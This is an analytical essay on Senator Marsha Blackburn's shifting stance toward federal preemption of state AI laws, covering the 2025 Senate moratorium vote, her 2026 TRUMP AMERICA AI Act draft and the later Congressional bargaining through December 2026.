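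In August, Blackburn announced that she was running for governor of Tennessee, which suggests another possible motive. A future governor might well side with the governors, and a candidate in Tennessee would not want to be blamed for weakening the ELVIS Act. But a candidate in a Republican primary would also want Trump's goodwill, which was a reason to keep the deal. If she was already thinking about the race in June, it could have influenced her either way.

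### Cruz's "outside interests" and Trump's silence

Cruz told the Senate that the agreement had protected children and artists and "would have passed easily," but that "outside interests opposed that deal." He said China hated it, and listed as other opponents California Governor Gavin Newsom, Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass, New York politician Zohran Mamdani, teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, transgender groups, and "radical leftwing groups" that he said wanted states to impose "woke AI." Moments before Blackburn spoke, he also made a more personal complaint that "in this body, your word is your currency."

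Cruz was right that outside groups had campaigned against the deal and that Blackburn had gone back on it. His list of opponents is much less convincing. He offered no evidence that China had acted to influence the outcome, and a conservative senator from Tennessee had little reason to take instructions from Newsom or Mamdani. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, noted that he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed him. He also left out Bannon and Davis. Naming them would have meant admitting that the deal had failed largely because of opposition in his own party.

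Trump probably approved of the compromise in private, but he did not endorse it publicly on Monday night, when an endorsement would have mattered most. Cruz said that when he spoke to the president "last night," Trump called the compromise "a terrific agreement." Nguyen also reports that Trump had approved it over the weekend, though she attributes this to unnamed reports. Commerce Secretary Lutnick and White House AI adviser David Sacks publicly supported the moratorium.

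Lobbyists had heard that Trump would issue a statement at 1 a.m., which would have made it easier for Republicans to support the moratorium, but no statement came. Davis says this was his doing. He told the Associated Press (*How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, 2025) that he had texted Trump directly and advised him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. When a reporter asked for Sacks's reaction after the vote, the White House said only that Trump was "fully supportive" of the bill the Senate had passed.

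Trump's silence is therefore well documented, but the claim that Davis influenced it comes from Davis himself. Trump also had a practical reason to stay out. He wanted the whole bill by July 4, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had threatened to vote against it if it returned to the House with the moratorium still in it. The House had passed its first version by a single vote. Trump could have liked the compromise and still decided not to fight for it.

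### What the 99 votes measured

Opponents of the moratorium needed 51 votes to remove it. Axios calculated on Monday night that if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus supported removal, four Republicans would have to join them. Three would not have been enough, because an amendment fails on a tie. Later in the same session, an unrelated amendment on airport safety failed 50 to 50.

Nguyen counted Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky as the first three Republicans, and Collins as the fourth. On that count, Blackburn's withdrawal was decisive. But before the deal, The Texas Tribune had listed Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the moratorium's most ardent opponents, and Gross expected both Johnson and Jerry Moran of Kansas to vote against it. If Hawley, Paul, Johnson and Moran had all voted with the Democrats, they could have removed the moratorium even with Blackburn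 on Cruz's side.

They might not have. The compromise might have satisfied some of them, and on Monday night one reporter still counted only three likely Republican opponents. Blackburn had also been the most prominent Republican critic, so her support would have given hesitant colleagues a reason to accept the deal, which they lost when she withdrew. Cruz's claim that the deal would have passed "easily" looks exaggerated, but it might well have passed.

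Once 51 votes were in sight, the other 48 were much weaker evidence of opposition to the moratorium. A Republican who liked the moratorium could no longer save it and had little to gain from defending it on the record. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies on AI, told Woolf that "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there." Cruz said on the floor that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter," and then voted to strike the provision he had spent a month promoting. The Senate held a recorded vote only because Blackburn requested one.

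Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, went further and said that this was not a real vote but a way for Republicans to save face. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* and suggests that party leaders would rather have a result that looked unanimous than a public list of where each senator stood. Cruz's proposal for a voice vote fits that explanation. Nguyen, by contrast, sees the 52 Republican votes for removal as a sign of the populist right's strength. The populists may have helped defeat the moratorium, but not all 52 votes are evidence of their strength, least of all Cruz's.

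Even the one vote against removal is weak evidence of support for the moratorium. It came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider budget bill and had just announced that he would not seek reelection. Mowshowitz says Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) cites a person with knowledge of the matter who said the vote may have been a mistake.

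The 99–1 vote shows that, by the early hours of July 1, neither Trump nor the Republican leadership was asking senators to defend the moratorium, and that almost no senator wanted to defend it unasked. It does not show that 99 senators opposed preemption, or even Blackburn's compromise. Cruz had withdrawn the compromise's five-year text, so the Senate removed the ten-year text and never voted on the compromise.

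## Whether she changed her mind about overriding state laws

Blackburn's record allows two readings. One is that from May 2025 onward she consistently held that federal law may override state AI laws only once Congress has put federal protections in place, and her deal with Cruz was a brief lapse. The other is that she had no fixed condition and changed her position to suit the people whose support she needed: Cruz and the White House on June 29, Bannon's audience and the child-safety groups on June 30, and Trump again by the end of the year.

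The deal is the main evidence against the view that Blackburn acted on principle. She accepted a five-year pause although Congress had passed neither KOSA nor a privacy law. Earlier that week, she had also offered Cruz a two-year pause that spared existing laws such as the ELVIS Act. The lapse therefore lasted most of a week, during which her condition was that Tennessee could keep the laws it had already passed, a different demand from the one she made in public.

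After July 1, she was no longer negotiating against a deadline, so her actions over the next year and a half are better evidence of what she believed.

### From defending state laws to complaining about a patchwork

In her column of July 7, 2025, Blackburn stated the condition more fully than she had before the vote. She wrote that states had "every right" to protect their residents until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation," such as KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and an online privacy framework. She also argued that states can respond quickly to a new problem, and that Congress can then, "if necessary," choose the best of their approaches as a national standard.

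The administration kept trying to block state AI laws. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of fighting state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose the part of their BEAD money not needed for building networks. Cruz had used the same broadband program to pressure states in June.

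An executive order cannot enact KOSA or NO FAKES. The lawsuits and the funding penalty could therefore begin before Congress passed any of the protections Blackburn had asked for, so a senator who held strictly to her July position had good reason to object.

She praised the order instead. Eight days later, in her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she said, "Instead of pushing AI amnesty," Trump had "rightfully called on Congress to pass federal standards and protections." She did not mention the task force or the BEAD penalty. She also said that the patchwork of state laws had "hindered AI innovation." Cruz had used that argument for the moratorium, and it fits poorly with her July column, which presented the same variety of state laws as a sign that the constitutional system was working.

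Her defenders can fairly reply that the order did not override any state law by itself. Alan Butler, the executive director of EPIC, wrote within days that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws." If he is right, the order could lead to preemption only through the courts or Congress, and Blackburn had endorsed the appeal to Congress. This defense doesn't explain her silence about the grants, which the administration could use against states without waiting for a new law.

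She evidently used "amnesty" to mean relief from state laws without federal rules to replace them. She had put her name on the five-year text, which fits that description apart from its exemptions.

### What the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would give and take

The December statement introduced a summary of her own bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Both "TRUMP" and "AMERICA" are acronyms, and the full title includes the phrase "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos," which is close to the language Commerce Secretary Lutnick had used to praise the moratorium. Blackburn released a discussion draft on March 18, 2026. It was 291 pages long, according to the law firm Proskauer's *White House AI framework stakes out national policy position*. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reported that she had been working on it with the White House while running for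 governor.

The draft contains the federal protections that the moratorium lacked. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists KOSA, NO FAKES and separate rules for AI chatbots used by children. AI developers would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and private individuals could sue a developer whose system caused harm because of a defective design or a failure to warn.

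Other parts of the draft go well beyond what she had asked for in 2025. The draft would end Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The December summary had proposed only to reform it. Under the draft, copying copyrighted works to train an AI model would not count as fair use, the exception to copyright that AI companies rely on. Outside auditors would check AI systems for bias against people based on their political affiliation.

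The draft also deals with catastrophic risk, a subject largely missing from Blackburn's case against the moratorium. Under a new program, the Department of Energy would test the most advanced systems and gather data on the likelihood of incidents such as humans losing control of an AI system or an adversary using one as a weapon. Her office's summary does not mention any power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

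The summary promises "one federal rulebook" but does not list the state laws it would replace. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), counts preemption of state law among the bill's main effects. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* says more cautiously that the draft would override "at least some" state AI laws.

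In June 2026, Blackburn's office described the preemption it was negotiating with the White House as "subject-matter" preemption, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. The term normally means that federal law displaces state law only on the subjects it covers. If Congress wrote rules for children's chatbots, for example, those would replace state chatbot rules, but a state law on insurance algorithms would survive unless Congress had regulated those too.

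Subject-matter preemption is close to a legal version of the condition Blackburn stated in 2025. The moratorium, by contrast, would have removed most state AI laws whether or not Congress had legislated on the same subject. But under subject-matter preemption, a weak federal law on chatbots, for example, could still replace a strict state one.

In two ways, Blackburn's bill would restrict states more than the five-year pause would have. The pause had an end date, but her office's summary of the bill gives none for the federal rules, so the override would presumably last until Congress changed it. The pause also applied only to states that took a share of the new broadband money. An ordinary preemption clause applies to all fifty states, so Tennessee could not avoid it by turning down a grant.

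The 2026 draft would preempt more state law, and for longer, than the measure she had persuaded the Senate to remove, and a critic could fault her for that. But it would also give children and artists new federal rights and let state attorneys general help enforce the new liability rules. The five-year text gave children and artists no new federal rights, though it tried to spare some state laws that already protected them, subject to the burden clause. Under the 2026 draft, Tennessee's legislature would lose some of its power, but the state's attorney general would gain new grounds for suing AI companies.

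The bill fits the principled reading well, except on privacy. In July 2025, Blackburn had named an online privacy framework as one of the laws that should come before preemption, but neither the December summary nor the March summary includes a general online privacy law. The December summary included a right to sue companies that used personal data for AI training without consent. The March summary no longer lists that right, and its remaining privacy provisions mostly concern minors.

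The draft also fits poorly with the political reading. On March 20, two days after Blackburn released it, the White House published its own framework, which Latham & Watkins described as broad preemption with a "light-touch" regulatory approach. Blackburn's draft would have created new grounds for suing AI companies and ended a legal protection that internet companies had relied on for thirty years. She put Trump's name on the bill and said she was codifying his agenda, but if she had only wanted to please the White House, she could have written a bill that was much easier for it to accept.

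Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP lawmakers push for new national AI legislation*, interprets the draft differently, as an attempt to overcome earlier resistance to preemption by adding protections for children, intellectual property and conservatives. That may describe what the White House wanted from the bill. But Blackburn had been promoting KOSA and NO FAKES before anyone proposed the moratorium, so she was more likely offering preemption in exchange for those protections.

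### Supporters on both sides of her reversal

Mike Davis and Steve Bannon, who had urged Blackburn to abandon the deal in June 2025, endorsed the bill in December. Davis said it carried out Trump's policy to "end the 50-state patchwork" and "preempt unlawful state overreach." Bannon credited her with defeating "the AI amnesty push" and praised the bill for creating an enforceable federal standard.

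Their opposition to the moratorium evidently did not come from a general belief in states' rights. Davis's complaints about AI companies had concerned copyright, children and conservative speech, all of which the bill addresses. But he also liked the bill because it pushed back on "blue-state speech policing and bias mandates." He was content for Congress to override state laws he already disliked, which is a more partisan test than the one Blackburn had set out.

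By April 2026, her office had quoted more than twenty supporters of the draft in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026). They included the Nashville Songwriters Association International, the recording industry's trade group, and ParentsSOS, a group of parents whose children died after online harms. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which both campaign for AI safeguards, also backed it. Blackburn could show support from the kinds of people she had said the moratorium would hurt.

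Most endorsers praised particular protections, however, and few mentioned overriding state laws. One exception was the Alliance for a Better Future, a group that wants strict rules for AI, which said the draft handled preemption "with care and thoughtfulness." The other endorsements are good evidence that people liked the protections Blackburn was offering, but much weaker evidence that her allies would accept overriding state laws in exchange.

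### The 2026 bargain

In June 2026, the White House and Blackburn were negotiating a package that would override some state AI laws and, in return, pass KOSA, NO FAKES and age-verification requirements. Her spokesperson told Axios that this was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety." *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the package was also to include the App Store Accountability Act, a bill on children's use of app stores.

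*A view from DC*, a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the talks as consistent with Blackburn's earlier, "more nuanced" approach to preemption. It also noted that the reported package covered children, creators and communities but not conservatives, the remaining group on her list. KOSA and NO FAKES had been on that list from the beginning and were still on it when she had to decide what to ask for.

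Critics objected to the trade for different reasons. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, wanted Congress to deal with the subjects separately, as the title of its *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026) indicates. The James Madison Institute wanted relief from state AI rules but thought KOSA and the other bills would restrict online speech. It called preemption on those terms a "Pyrrhic victory" and advised the White House to reject the trade.

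Child-safety groups had the opposite worry. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported on June 24 that they were uncomfortable with preempting state laws, and that factions in the White House disagreed about how far any preemption should go. The House had also produced a version of KOSA without a duty of care for platforms. If Blackburn's bargain had ended up combining that version with subject-matter preemption, states could have lost stricter child-safety laws in exchange for a federal law without its most important provision. Her spokesperson specified the Senate version of KOSA, which suggests she saw the danger.

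Cruz was another obstacle. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, says that he told Trump in the Oval Office that summer that the package had no realistic path through the Senate. Cruz had tried to get preemption through Congress in June 2025, but a year later he was discouraging the president from a deal that included it. He may have thought the votes weren't there, but he also had a different bill in mind.

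In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading talks on that bill, which would cover the most advanced AI models. Stan (2026), summarizing Reuters in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would override state AI laws, require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of some unsafe models. The senators had not published a text.

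Blackburn was not among the three senators running the talks. Their September proposal and hers would both impose a duty of care on developers, but theirs concerned catastrophic risks such as biological and nuclear threats, while hers covered foreseeable harm to users. The reported terms of the September proposal did not mention KOSA or NO FAKES, so Congress could have met a general demand for federal protections before preemption without passing the two bills she cared about most.

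She then tried to pass one of them, NO FAKES, by itself. The Senate Judiciary Committee had approved it unanimously on June 18, as McDermott reported in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). On September 30, Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting. Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. He raised concerns about free speech, including whether the bill could affect satire, and told her he was "happy to work with you."

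In this episode, Blackburn was asking for a federal protection outside the larger preemption package. She had been prepared to accept a wider override of state AI laws in exchange for NO FAKES, but she was happy to have it without the override. That is hard to explain if preemption had become her main goal. Her own proposals after June 2025, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act and the June package, fit the same pattern because both combined preemption with KOSA and NO FAKES.

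Her praise for Trump's order remains the strongest evidence for the political reading. The order let the administration sue states and withhold grants before Congress had passed the protections she had asked for, so she held a president she supported to a looser standard than the bills she wrote.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast described the main attempts to override state AI laws over the previous year as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, "none of them a statute." ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that many states were increasingly regulating AI despite the executive order.

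NO FAKES was still stalled after Cruz's objection. The House had passed its own child safety package by July 1, according to McKinnon's *'The House Is on Fire'* (2026). A Senate committee later approved four separate bills, setting up a conflict with the House package, which several senators had called "toothless," according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The central disagreement over KOSA, whether platforms should have a duty of care, was therefore still unresolved seventeen months after Blackburn named the bill as a condition for preemption.

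The leading preemption bill in the House is now the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. An earlier draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but would preserve generally applicable laws and state protections for minors. Most of the laws Blackburn defended in 2025 fall outside those areas, as do both of the ELVIS Act's main rules.

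Trahan wants to go further and make the federal rules a floor, so states could keep laws that protect people more. Democrats will control the House from January, which improves the chances of that approach. A floor would also prevent a weak federal rule from displacing a stronger state one, which could happen under Blackburn's subject-matter preemption.

Blackburn will not be in the Senate to vote on it. She won the Tennessee governorship in November and must resign her seat to take office, according to the Associated Press' *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee* (2026). Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so another senator would have to reintroduce her proposals.
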